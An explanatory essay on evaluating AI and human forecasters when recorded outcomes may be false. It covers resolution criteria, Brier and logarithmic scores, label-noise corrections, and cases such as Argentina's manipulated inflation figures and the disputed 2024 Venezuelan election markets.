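# Grading AI forecasts when the recorded outcomes may be false

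## What does it mean to resolve a forecast?

A forecasting question asks about something nobody knows yet, such as whether a country's inflation will exceed 10% this year. The forecaster answers with a probability. Later, a person, official body, vote or program, called the resolver, determines the answer. This decision is the question's resolution. Organisers of forecasting tournaments have long ranked people by collecting their probabilities on many questions, waiting for the answers, and computing a score. Researchers now rank AI models the same way. Tests of whether a model tells the truth work similarly, except that the answers usually exist before the model replies. In both cases, whoever supplies the answers can make mistakes and may have a reason to give false ones.

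Four things lie between the inflation question and a forecaster's score, and everyday speech runs them together as "the answer":

1. The *true outcome* is what happened to prices in the country.
2. The *published figure* comes from the resolution source, meaning the publication, dataset or instrument that the resolver relies on. Here that is the monthly release of the national statistics office.
3. The *ruling* is the resolver's yes or no, after reading the published figure against the wording of the question.
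4. The *recorded outcome*, also called the label, is the 1 (yes) or 0 (no) in the dataset. It is the only one of the four that enters the scoring formula.

Usually all four agree. But each can part from the one before it, and it often happens without anybody cheating.

### From the wording to the label

A question's wording matters even before anyone starts to resolve it, because a word like "inflation" can refer to several numbers. For April 2025, Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2025) published an annual rate of 3.5% on the Consumer Prices Index, 4.1% on a version of that index that includes owner-occupiers' housing costs, and 4.5% on the Retail Prices Index. A question about whether UK inflation would pass 4% that month would resolve to no on the first measure and yes on the other two.

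A workable question needs resolution criteria, the detailed rules for deciding its outcome. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, compares these criteria to a legal contract. *YOYCPI*, an inflation contract on the American exchange Kalshi, shows how detailed they can be. Its terms specify one source, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), and one number, the twelve-month rise in the all-items index for urban consumers, before seasonal adjustment, to one decimal place. They also set the minute at which the exchange reads that number and exclude any later revision. For AI evaluations, *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) uses a less formal test, in which an AI agent vets each draft question by judging whether ten people who looked at the question and the source would broadly agree on the outcome.

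Even if a question's wording is sound, the statistics office can publish a wrong figure. About two weeks after the April 2025 release, the ONS announced that the Department for Transport had supplied faulty data, which overstated the number of vehicles liable for first-year rates of vehicle tax. With correct data, the main inflation rate would have been 3.402% instead of 3.528%, or 3.4% after rounding. Under its revisions policy, the ONS left the official figure unchanged, and its next monthly bulletin still gave April as 3.5%, with a note that the figure was too high. The published answer to a question on whether the rate would reach 3.5% is therefore permanently yes, although the true answer is no.

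(Even "true" takes some care here. No instrument reads off inflation directly; statisticians build it from a sample of prices. For a question like this one, the sensible meaning of "true outcome" is the figure the office would reach by applying its stated method to correct data.)

A source can also publish nothing. The US government shutdown of October and November 2025 halted most price collection, and according to the BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*, the agency issued no October release, although prices still changed that month. To compute November's index, the BLS used September's survey prices in place of October's, and April's rents in place of October's rents, which can understate inflation when prices are rising. The risk is greater for forecasts with longer horizons. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, a post on the Effective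 Altruism Forum, gives the example of a question that depends on a media outlet that later closes.

Kalshi's terms contain a formula for resolving the contract when the inflation figure is missing. It divides the last available index value by the value twelve months earlier, raises the result to the power 13/12 and subtracts one. As written, this gives thirteen months of price growth at the old pace, but the contract covers twelve. If inflation had been running at a steady 9.5%, the formula would return 1.095^(13/12) − 1, or about 10.3%, and a contract on "above 10%" would pay out as a yes even though nobody had misreported anything. If missing data leave the outcome undetermined, the exchange's rulebook also lets Kalshi split the money in a way it considers fair.

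Metaculus relies more on judgement. Only its administrators can resolve questions, and its competition rules give it sole discretion over the final ruling. Administrators mark a question Ambiguous when reality is unclear, for instance because reports conflict, and annul it when reality is clear but the question failed to provide for it. Neither kind counts towards anybody's score. The AI resolver in *CruxBench* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, has similar instructions. It must use only explicit evidence, never guess, and return "unresolvable" if the data are missing, the criteria are ambiguous or the evidence conflicts. These rules are prudent, but the questions they exclude are unlikely to be a random sample. A country with chaotic statistics would presumably have a larger share of its questions excluded than a country with good statistics.

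Copying the ruling into a dataset is mostly clerical work, but the copy can end up wrong. People occasionally type a 0 for a 1, and rulings can change after they are copied. Metaculus sometimes re-resolves a question after finding a mistake, and a question about an election may resolve on the early call and again if the final count disagrees. A researcher who downloaded the outcomes before the change has the old label until someone refreshes the file.

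### Turning the label into a score

A scoring rule takes a probability and a recorded outcome and gives back a number. One of the most widely used comes from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried about forecasters who "hedge", that is, who state something other than what they believe because it will score better. For a yes-or-no question the modern form of the Brier score is

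(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is the outcome, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. Say a model gave an 80% chance that inflation would exceed 10%, inflation did exceed 10%, and the label correctly reads 1. The model scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. A rival that gave 30% scores 0.49, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. (Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so it runs from 0 to 2 and comes out at double the modern number.)

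Why square the gap? Consider a forecaster who believes the chance is 70%, under a rule that charges the plain distance between p and y. Stating 70% costs 0.42 on average. Stating 100% costs only 0.30, so the rule rewards bluster. Under the Brier score the same forecaster expects 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 90% and 0.30 for stating 100%. In general, somebody who believes q and states p expects a score of

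q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right is the uncertainty of the event itself, which the forecaster cannot change. The second is zero only when p equals q. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) define a scoring rule in general as proper if no other forecast has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened.

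One score is weak evidence of skill, since an event correctly given an 80% chance still fails to happen one time in five. To compare two forecasters, one averages their scores over the same questions, because the choice of questions also affects the average. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16 who wants to lower it should skip every question whose probability lies between 20% and 80%. Even a forecaster who knows the exact probability should expect to score above 0.16 on such a question. If an evaluator lets models choose their questions, their scores will therefore depend on which questions they chose as well as how well they forecast.

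All of these guarantees concern the y in the formula, which is whatever the dataset holds, true or false.

### Error, ambiguity and corruption

A label can go bad for quite different reasons. Three invented cases, all on the question of whether inflation will exceed 10% this year:

- *Honest error.* A clerk at the statistics office pastes November's food prices into December's sheet. The office publishes 9.7% where the right calculation gives 10.2%. Nobody gains by it.
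- *Ambiguous wording.* Prices in December stand 10.6% above the previous December, but the average rate over the year is 9.1%. "This year" fits both readings, and the resolver has to pick one.
- *Corruption.* An election is near, and the finance minister orders the office to price bread at an official rate that no shop honours. The office publishes 9.7% where the right calculation gives 10.2%.

The clerk and the minister produce the same label, so nobody can tell error from corruption by looking at a single entry. Over many entries they should behave differently. A clerk's slips have no particular reason to favour one side or to multiply when more money rides on the answer. Corruption has both. (Honest mistakes can lean one way too, as carried-forward prices do when inflation is high, so a lean alone proves nothing.)

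The ambiguous question may have no false label at all, because its wording never settled which fact it was about. Better drafting helps, but it can lead to questions being resolved on technicalities. A commenter on *ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observed that it is not uncommon for Metaculus to rule against the fairly clear common-sense answer because of something most people would call a technicality. Good drafting also doesn't protect against the minister's forgery. Ten readers who looked at the question and the forged 9.7% would all agree on "no". Their agreement would be evidence that the question was clearly worded, but not evidence of the actual price of bread.

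### The event and the report of the event

The questions "Will inflation exceed 10%?" and "Will the statistics office report inflation above 10%?" can call for different forecasts. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that inflation will exceed 10%, and expects the office to conceal high inflation one time in three and never to report it falsely. The forecaster should answer 60% to the first question and 40% to the second.

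In its question checklist, Metaculus asks writers to decide whether a question is about the underlying fact or a source's report of it. If the question is when the World Health Organization will announce the end of a pandemic, the announcement is itself the event. If the question is whether 2021 will be the hottest year on record according to NASA, most people care about the temperature, and NASA is a convenient way to learn it. Metaculus assumes by default that a question is about the true answer unless the author stresses otherwise, and its administrators try to replace a source that has become defunct or inadequate. In Kalshi's inflation contract, by contrast, the outcome is the BLS figure at expiration, even if that figure is later corrected.

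The same false figure can therefore produce a wrong label for the first kind of question and a correct label for the second. A model that predicted the minister's interference and forecast a published rate below 10% deserves its good score on the second kind, but it would be a mistake to treat that score as a measure of how well the model forecasts prices.

Questions about reports can be hard to resolve when the answer depends on particular words. The Metaculus checklist advises against asking when a losing presidential candidate will "concede", because public figures under pressure tend to choose vague language, and forecasters then argue over whether the statement counts as a concession.

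### Prediction markets and oracles

A bad label on a forecasting platform affects someone's place on a leaderboard or, at most, their share of a prize, but on a prediction market it pays the wrong traders. The Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets* (2026) defines these markets as exchanges that specialise in event contracts, whose payoff depends on whether a specific event occurs. A contract on whether inflation will exceed 10% might pay $1 if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no. If it trades at 62 cents, buyers and sellers collectively put the chance at roughly 62%, which is why people read market prices as forecasts.

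According to the Congressional Research Service, trading over the year to February 2026 came to $39.7 billion on Kalshi and $36.2 billion on its main rival, Polymarket. The regulator, the CFTC, reports in *Prediction Markets* (2026) that American exchanges listed about five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, and about 1,600 in 2025. Each contract needs a ruling on its outcome, and the traders who lose would have been better off with a different ruling.

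Kalshi, a federally supervised exchange, rules on outcomes itself. Polymarket's main exchange runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies. Programs stored on the ledger, called smart contracts, hold the traders' stakes and pay the winners automatically. Such a program can't look up the inflation rate because, as *Oracles*, a guide on the Ethereum blockchain's website, explains, every computer on the network reruns the program and has to get the same result. If each computer fetched the rate from a web page, one might read 9.8% before a revision and another 10.1% after it, and their copies of the ledger would no longer match. So the program reads only what is already on the ledger, and somebody has to put the outcome there. An oracle is a system that gives blockchain programs this outside information.

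The program cannot check what it receives. *A Study of Blockchain Oracles* (2020) describes truth as "created by the oracle itself" rather than passed along. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) treats an oracle's answer on Polymarket as final once nobody can change it through the ordinary challenge route and the contract can act on it, but adds that calling an answer final does not mean it is true. Settlement comes next, when the payout becomes enforceable against the stakes, followed by redemption, when a holder collects. A Metaculus administrator who discovers a mistake can re-resolve the question and recompute the scores, but once the winners of a smart contract have collected, finding the mistake does not bring the money back.

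## What does a score measure when the recorded outcome is false?

Suppose a dataset has 100 questions like the one on inflation, each about a different country, and prices really do rise by more than 10% in 80 of the countries. In 40 of those 80, the statistics office hides this by publishing a figure of 10% or less. No office reports high inflation that didn't happen, so the dataset records 40 ones and 60 zeros. A forecaster who answered 80% to every question matched the true frequency exactly, but looks badly overconfident when judged against those labels.

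Let p be the true probability of the event and s the probability that the forecaster states. Let e1 be the chance that a true yes is recorded as a no, and e0 the chance that a true no is recorded as a yes. In the example, p = 0.8, e1 = 0.5 and e0 = 0. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, use the same model of errors for training classifiers on unreliable data, and they list deliberate corruption by an adversary as one source of unreliability. The model assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true answer. That assumption is often fair for clerical errors but doubtful for corruption, and many of the problems below arise when it fails.

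### The forecast that scores best

A label can read 1 for two reasons: the event happened and the record is right, or the event didn't happen and the record is wrong. Adding the two gives the chance r that the label reads 1:

r = p(1 − e1) + (1 − p)e0.

The Brier formula contains the label and not the event, so the algebra of the previous section carries over with r in the place of the true probability. Somebody who states s expects a score of

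r(1 − r) + (s − r)².

This is lowest at s = r. The rule still rewards an honest probability, but of the event being recorded as having happened rather than of it happening. The same holds for the logarithmic score and every other strictly proper rule. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) gives the same result for measurements used to verify weather forecasts. Under a proper score, no forecast can, on average, beat the distribution of the observations, errors included.

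The formula for r can be rearranged as r = e0 + p(1 − e0 − e1), which shows that recording errors pull every probability towards e0/(e0 + e1). If errors are equally likely in both directions, that point is 50%, and the best-scoring forecasts are closer to 50% than the true probabilities are. This fits the remark in *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) that noisy verification generally favours more dispersed forecasts. If the only error is concealment, the point is zero, and the score favours forecasts that are too low for every true probability above zero. For instance, when an office hides half of all yeses, the best-scoring forecast for a true probability of 30% is 15%, which is further from 50% than the true probability is.

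The squeeze also occurs when one AI model marks another's answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. By the formula above, a model that is right 50% of the time would score 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 84%.

Even low error rates can matter, depending on the scoring rule. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that automated resolution got 1–5% of the answers wrong in one set of machine-generated questions. It also shows that when label noise is constant, forecasters can score better under the logarithmic score by "clamping" their probabilities (keeping them away from 0 and 1). Suppose 3% of labels are wrong in each direction and an event has a true probability of 99.9%. The average logarithmic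 loss is then 0.215 for a forecast of 99.9% and only 0.138 for a forecast of 97%. With correct labels, the losses would be 0.008 and 0.034. Under the Brier score, the two forecasts do almost equally well with the noisy labels (0.031 and 0.030), because the penalty for a single mistake is never more than 1.

### A better forecaster with a worse score

With half of the true yeses concealed, r is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Compare a forecaster who answers 80% to all hundred questions with one who answers 40%:

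| Forecast | Expected Brier score against the record | Expected Brier score against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.24 + (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.40 | 0.16 + (0.8 − 0.8)² = 0.16 |
| 40% | 0.24 + (0.4 − 0.4)² = 0.24 | 0.16 + (0.4 − 0.8)² = 0.32 |

Lower scores are better, so the ranking reverses. The forecaster who was right about prices should have beaten the one who was wrong by 40 percentage points, but instead loses by exactly the same margin. Using ten thousand questions instead of a hundred would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking.

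False labels reverse the ranking of two forecasters who each give one answer throughout only if the midpoint between their answers lies between r and p. Here the midpoint is 60%, and r and p are 40% and 80%. If the second forecaster had said 10%, the midpoint would have been 45%, which is still inside the range, so the ranking would still have been wrong. If the first had said 80% and the second 95%, the midpoint would have been 87.5%, which is outside the range, so both would have scored very badly but in the right order. Light concealment therefore mostly confuses the ranking of forecasters who are close together, as they are at the top of most leaderboards.

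*Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* (Ferro, 2017) describes this reversal for weather forecasts, including those of tornadoes and aircraft icing. It adds that changes in the quality of the observations can hide changes in the quality of the forecasts. Suppose a model answers 50% one year and the correct 80% the next. With honest labels, its score would fall from 0.25 to 0.16. If the statistics offices start concealing one true yes in five in the second year, that year's score is about 0.26 instead, which hides the improvement.

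### Why the labels cannot show what is missing

An evaluator who sees 40 ones in a hundred labels might hope to notice that something is off. But nothing in the labels is off. Very different worlds produce the same dataset:

| World | p | e1 | e0 | Share of labels reading 1 | True score of 80% | True score of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offices hide half of all high inflation | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 40% | 0.16 | 0.32 |
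| Offices are honest | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Offices invent some high inflation | 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 | 40% | 0.52 | 0.20 |

Statisticians call this an identification problem because the data determine only r, which depends on three unknowns. Even if the evaluator is sure that nobody invents high inflation, so that e0 = 0, the true probability could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. The evaluator can't tell from r how often high inflation occurred but was concealed.

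A calibration check can't show on its own whether the forecasts or the recorded outcomes are wrong. It groups a forecaster's answers by probability and compares each group with how often its events were recorded as happening. Suppose events given 20%, 40% and 80% are recorded as happening 10%, 20% and 40% of the time. Either the forecaster doubles every probability and the records are accurate, or the forecaster is perfectly calibrated and half of all yeses are recorded as no. The plot is the same in both cases. Most readers would choose the first explanation because overconfidence is common, and they would usually be right, but they would be assuming that the records are accurate.

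### Correcting for known error rates

If somebody does know e0 and e1, the damage is reversible on average. The idea is to replace the two ordinary Brier scores with two new numbers, c1 for a label of 1 and c0 for a label of 0, chosen so that the errors cancel. When the truth is yes, the label reads 1 with probability 1 − e1 and 0 with probability e1, and the average should equal the score that a correct label would have given. The same should hold when the truth is no. So

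(1 − e1)c1 + e1c0 = (1 − s)²

e0c1 + (1 − e0)c0 = s².

Two equations with two unknowns give

c1 = [(1 − e0)(1 − s)² − e1s²] / (1 − e0 − e1)

c0 = [(1 − e1)s² − e0(1 − s)²] / (1 − e0 − e1).

Natarajan and colleagues prove this for loss functions, the penalties that a classifier is trained to reduce. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2022) extends it to forecasts and shows that it works with any strictly proper rule, provided that the evaluator knows the exact error rates.

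In the running example, c1 is 2(1 − s)² − s² and c0 is s². For the forecaster who said 80%, the corrected Brier score is therefore −0.56 when the label is 1 and 0.64 when it is 0. The score for a label of 1 is negative because it compensates for an error elsewhere in the dataset. For every yes recorded correctly, another was recorded as a no. The forecaster scored 0.64 on that mislabeled yes instead of the correct 0.04, an excess of 0.60. The correction subtracts this excess from the 0.04 scored on the correctly recorded yes, which gives −0.56.

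Over the hundred questions, the average is 0.4 × (−0.56) + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.16. For the forecaster who said 40%, the two numbers are 0.56 and 0.16, and the average is 0.4 × 0.56 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.32. These averages equal the two forecasters' scores against the truth, so they rank the forecasters correctly.

*Properization* (2018) sets out a simpler repair for measurement noise. The forecaster states a probability for the true event, and the evaluator uses the known error rates to convert it into a probability for the recorded outcome, which is then scored against the record. An answer of 80% becomes 40% and scores 0.24, while an answer of 40% becomes 20% and scores 0.28. Honest answers again get the best expected score, and no score is negative. But the gap has shrunk from 0.16 to 0.04, and scores can no longer be compared across datasets. A perfect forecaster on the concealed questions gets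 0.24, while someone who says 60% for events that are also 80% likely, but correctly labeled, gets 0.20 and appears better. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* makes the general point that properness does not guarantee the right ranking when noise levels differ. It calls for a score whose expected value is the same as it would be without noise, and the surrogate rule provides one.

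### Where the correction breaks down

Both c1 and c0 divide by 1 − e0 − e1, so they are undefined when the two error rates add up to 1. In that case, a label of 1 is as likely after a true no as after a true yes, so the label carries no information about the event. This happens when an office never reports high inflation (e1 = 1, e0 = 0) or when a resolver flips a coin. If the rates add up to more than 1, the formula works again, because reports that are usually the opposite of the truth still carry information about the event.

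The corrected scores become too noisy to use long before e0 + e1 reaches 1. Liu and colleagues show that the variance of these scores is r(1 − r)/(1 − e0 − e1)², times the square of the gap between the forecaster's two possible uncorrected scores. For the hundred countries, this is six times the variance with correct labels, so an evaluator needs about six times as many independent questions for the same precision. If the offices hid 90% of high inflation instead of half, the evaluator would need about 46 times as many.

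The correction also requires an estimate of the error rates, and a wrong estimate can reverse the ranking. If the records are honest and p is really 0.4, but an evaluator assumes that half of all yeses are missing, the labels are the same as before. The corrected scores are therefore also the same, 0.16 for the answer of 80% and 0.32 for 40%. The true scores are 0.40 and 0.24, so the correction has created the kind of reversal it was meant to remove. In this example, the winner changes once the assumed rate of concealment passes one in three, so evaluators who disagree moderately about how often a government lies can reach opposite conclusions about which forecaster is better.

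People who grade with AI judges estimate the error rates from a calibration set, which is a set of answers that humans have already marked as correct or incorrect. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the standard method, published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978, which rearranges the formula for r to get p = (r − e0)/(1 − e0 − e1). In weather research, *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment* takes a similar approach to tornado sightings and pilots' reports of icing, using gold-standard data or expert opinion to characterise the errors. The nearest equivalent for forecasting questions is to audit a random sample. This is practical when the errors are a clerk's slips, but less practical when a government controls all the price data in the country.

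Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show how several unreliable sources can stand in for one reliable one. Suppose three sources each miss half of all true yeses, independently of one another, and never report a false one. With p = 0.8, each reports yes 40% of the time, any two both report yes 20% of the time, and all three do so 10% of the time. With three truthful sources and p = 0.4, all three rates would be 40%. A single source would report yes 40% of the time in both cases, but the rates of agreement distinguish them. In general, these rates determine p, e0 and e1, as long as the evaluator knows whether yes is more common than no. Without that fact, the evaluator could not tell truthful sources from a case in which every outcome is reversed and every source reports the opposite of the truth, because the data would be identical.

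The method assumes that the sources make errors independently. If three newspapers all reprint the statistics office's figure, they agree every time, and their agreement rates are 40%, 40% and 40%, as they would be if all three reported the truth. The method can therefore detect scattered mistakes but not a lie that every source repeats. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project that tried surrogate scoring on forecasting questions with no resolution. The remaining challenge it identifies is finding a stand-in outcome with known error rates.

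Corruption causes a further difficulty even when the average error rates are known precisely. In the earlier example, 50 of the hundred countries might have an election coming, with inflation passing 10% in 40 of them and in 40 of the other 50. The offices hide every case in the countries with an election coming and report every case in the others. Half of all yeses are missing, as before, and an evaluator who knows this applies the same correction to every question.

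The forecaster who says 80% everywhere still gets a corrected score of 0.16, which is correct. Suppose a rival has worked out what the offices are doing, and answers 80% in the countries without an election and 0% in the others. The rival's average score against the truth is 0.48, which is very poor, but the corrected average is −0.16. That negative average would at least reveal a problem, since an average of true Brier scores can't be below zero. The problem would be harder to spot if the offices hid only four in five yeses before elections and the rival answered 16% there. The corrected average would then be about 0.02, which looks excellent, while the true average would be about 0.36.

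Liu and colleagues' theorem requires that, given the true outcome, the error in the record is independent of what the forecaster knows. That condition fails here because a forecaster who can tell which questions matter to the minister knows something about the error. The remedy is to use a separate pair of error rates for every question, or at least for every type of question, and *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) describes corrections of this kind. These corrections require the most knowledge where it is hardest to get. In the countries that hide everything, e1 is 1, so even perfect knowledge of the rates would not help.

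Error rates can also differ between the forecasters or models being compared. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example with real data, in which AI judges marked two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. The standard correction, using a single pair of error rates for both models, put Gemma 33 points behind, with the confidence interval for the difference well below zero. This happened because the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, for which 1 − e0 − e1 was about 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. A different estimator, calibrated separately for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points rather than 4.8.

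### When predicting the record is what the user wants

A forecaster who says 40% might fairly object that the task was to predict an entry in a dataset, that the entry came out as predicted, and that foreseeing what an official body will publish takes real knowledge of politics and institutions. A trader in Kalshi's inflation contract is paid on the published figure, as is anyone holding a bond whose payments follow the official index. A diplomat may need to know what a government will announce more than what is true. For these people, r is the right target and an ordinary score against the record measures the right skill.

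Paleka and colleagues recommend that final claims about a forecasting system ideally rest on live trading for profit on prediction markets. This test is demanding and hard to fake, but profit depends on how the market resolves, and they also note that Polymarket has repeatedly had mistaken or controversial resolutions. A trading record is therefore evidence of skill at predicting resolutions, and it is evidence of skill at predicting events only to the extent that resolutions match what happened.

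Even someone who wants to grade forecasts against the record has to specify which version, because records can be revised. Paleka and colleagues mention the energy company Enron, which in 2002 drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer hold the original figures. A model tested today on what Enron would report for 2000 may be graded against figures that no investor saw that year.

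Unlike the trader, an aid agency deciding whether to send food needs p, because whether people can afford bread depends on its actual price. Suppose the agency acts when the chance of high inflation is above 60%. The forecaster who scores best on the recorded outcomes reports 40%, so the agency sends no food, even though the true probability is 80%. It could recover the 80% by dividing 0.4 by 0.5, but only if it knew the rate of concealment, and finding that rate involves all the difficulties described in the previous section. Developers who use scoring rules as training rewards, as Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) do in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, face a similar problem, because the reward moves the model's forecasts towards r as well.

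The score also doesn't show how a forecaster arrived at 40%. One forecaster may believe that inflation is 80% likely to pass the threshold and that the office will hide it half the time. Another may trust the office completely and think high inflation is 40% likely. They will get the same score whatever the office publishes, but the aid agency would want to hire the first and avoid the second. The agency can tell them apart by asking for two probabilities, one for the event and one for the published figure, although it can use the labels to grade only the probability for the published figure.

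## When do trusted sources report falsely?

The finance minister in the invented inflation case has a reason to falsify the figure whether or not anyone bets on it. Betting creates the motive to falsify an airport weather reading or a reporter's two lines about a missile, because strangers can then win money on them. An evaluator can often foresee the minister's motive by asking who produces the figure and who wants it to look good. To foresee tampering with the weather station, the evaluator has to ask how much money depends on the reading and how easily somebody could change it.

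### Official figures with something to hide

In January 2007, Argentina's government replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index at INDEC, the national statistics institute. From then until 2015, INDEC published inflation figures that few independent economists believed. Low figures made the government look competent and reduced its payments on debt linked to the official index.

Cavallo (2013), in *Online and official price indexes*, compared INDEC's inflation figures for Argentina with an index of online prices. He used software to collect prices daily from the websites of large supermarkets from October 2007 to March 2011. His index rose by about 20% a year, while the official one rose by about 8%. At those averages, a question on whether annual inflation would exceed 10% resolves to no on the official figure and yes on the online one.

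The gap alone would prove little. Supermarket websites leave out rents, bus fares and haircuts, and their prices might simply rise faster than other prices. Cavallo therefore applied the same procedure to Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, where the online index stayed close to the official one, so it is hard to blame the method for what he found in Argentina. (Venezuela's price statistics passed this test, although its electoral authority features below. Trust in one official series doesn't carry over to everything else that the same state publishes.)

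In 2011 Argentina's government began fining consultancies that published their own inflation estimates. Cavallo was able to continue his check partly because he worked in the United States, from prices that anyone could read. He would probably have missed a smaller lie, because online and official indexes never match exactly. If an office understated inflation by one percentage point, its figures would look much like those of an honest office with a slightly different shopping basket. Yet one point is enough to reverse the recorded answer to a question whose threshold is near the true rate.

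Economic growth is harder to check than supermarket prices, but richer places tend to emit more light at night, and satellites can measure that light independently of any statistics office. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martínez, 2022) compares reported GDP with satellite measurements of night-time light across more than 180 countries over about two decades. For the same growth in light, autocracies report more GDP growth than democracies. Martínez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so a true rate of 3% would be reported as roughly 4%.

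The estimate assumes that light and real output are related in the same way under both kinds of government. That assumption could fail without anyone lying, for example if autocracies build factories where democracies build suburbs. Martínez controls for many such differences. He also finds that the exaggeration appears mainly once a country has become too rich for the cheap World Bank loans meant for poor countries, as one would expect if governments exaggerate when they benefit from it. But 35% is an average over many countries and years. An evaluator could use it to guess the error rate for a whole class of questions, but not to show that a particular country's figure for a particular year is false, because light also varies for reasons unrelated to output.

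An official source can come under pressure without publishing anything false. On 1 August 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak hiring in July and cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and called the figures rigged without offering evidence. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed commissioner in his first term, said a commissioner sees the estimates only after the staff have finished them.

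The next monthly report was no more flattering, with only 22,000 new jobs in August and June's small gain revised to a loss of 13,000. That is decent evidence against immediate tampering, but much weaker evidence against slower effects, such as staff becoming reluctant to publish an awkward revision or a later commissioner changing a method for political reasons. The bureau's estimates have a built-in check because employers also report their staff numbers to the states for unemployment insurance. If someone inflated the monthly survey for long, the two counts would diverge, and whoever was responsible would have to explain the gap.

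### The Venezuelan election of 2024

Venezuela held a presidential election on 28 July 2024. The next day, its National Electoral Council (CNE) declared that President Nicolás Maduro had won about 51% of the vote, against 44% for the opposition candidate, Edmundo González. GZERO Media's *Who actually won in Venezuela?* describes the council as aligned with Maduro. The council did not publish the tally sheets behind its figures. Its website had been down for eleven days when the news site CriptoNoticias reported on the dispute, and the government blamed a cyberattack.

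Venezuelan voting machines print a tally sheet when the polls close, and party witnesses can keep a copy. The opposition had organised its witnesses to collect these copies. The opposition said it held more than 83% of the sheets and that they showed over seven million votes for González. Rekt's *Hedging Bets*, an anonymous account of the affair, describes a public website with over 24,000 sheets and a 30-point lead for González. The Carter Center, an American organisation, had observed the vote at the council's invitation, and the head of its mission said González had won. GZERO Media's *US declares Edmundo González rightful winner of Venezuela election* reported that the US government agreed on 1 August, while Brazil, Mexico and Colombia asked Venezuela to release detailed tallies.

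Polymarket had a contract that would pay out if Maduro "wins". Under its rules, reprinted in *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful*, the primary source was "official information from Venezuela", but "a consensus of credible reporting will also suffice". The rules did not cover a disagreement between the two.

Traders at first treated the official result as decisive. Rekt reports that Maduro's price was 75–80% before the vote and rose to 95% after the council's announcement. It then fell to 75% on 2 August and 57% on 5 August. CriptoNoticias reports that an initial ruling for Maduro went to review. Polymarket settles disputed outcomes by a vote among holders of a crypto token, and they chose González. By 6 August the market, with $6.15 million bet on it, had resolved in his favour.

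Other platforms resolved their questions to Maduro. Manifold, where people mostly trade with play money, had asked whom the CNE would declare the winner, and the CNE had plainly declared Maduro. Metaculus also resolved to Maduro, though its wording was much like Polymarket's, with official results "or other credible sources". A forecaster who had given Maduro an 80% chance would therefore get a Brier score of 0.04 against the Metaculus label and 0.64 against Polymarket's.

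### Following the authority or following the evidence

A resolver who follows the named authority has to answer "Maduro". This rule lets traders know in advance what will count, requires the resolver only to read an announcement, and avoids arguments about whose reporting is credible. The post's author would probably have resolved the contract to Maduro because of the word "primary", while doubting that anyone seriously believed Maduro had won legitimately. But the authority was close to one of the candidates. A forecaster who had judged Venezuela's voters correctly would have got a bad score because the losing side could decide the recorded outcome.

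A resolver who follows the evidence answers "González", and here the evidence was unusually good. The tally sheets came from the official voting machines, and the witnesses had their copies before the council announced anything. Without the sheets, the resolver would have had to rely on exit polls and the statements of foreign governments, which are much weaker evidence but can still move a market. In the discussion under the post, the author noted that Maduro's price had fallen to 63%, probably because of the American announcement, which was neither official information from Venezuela nor a count of votes. Following the evidence also gives the resolver more discretion, which a careless or bribed resolver could use to overrule an honest source.

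The ruling for González therefore recorded the true outcome, but it relied on a doubtful reading of the contract. Someone who bought Maduro shares at 95 cents after the council's announcement, relying on the word "primary", has a fair complaint. An evaluator who wants to know which AI model understood Venezuelan voters should still prefer Polymarket's label to Metaculus's. For questions about events, evidence should be able to overrule an authority, provided the question's rules allow it beforehand and the evidence comes from a record the authority doesn't control. If no such record exists, it is more honest to ask what the authority will announce and grade the answer as a forecast of that announcement.

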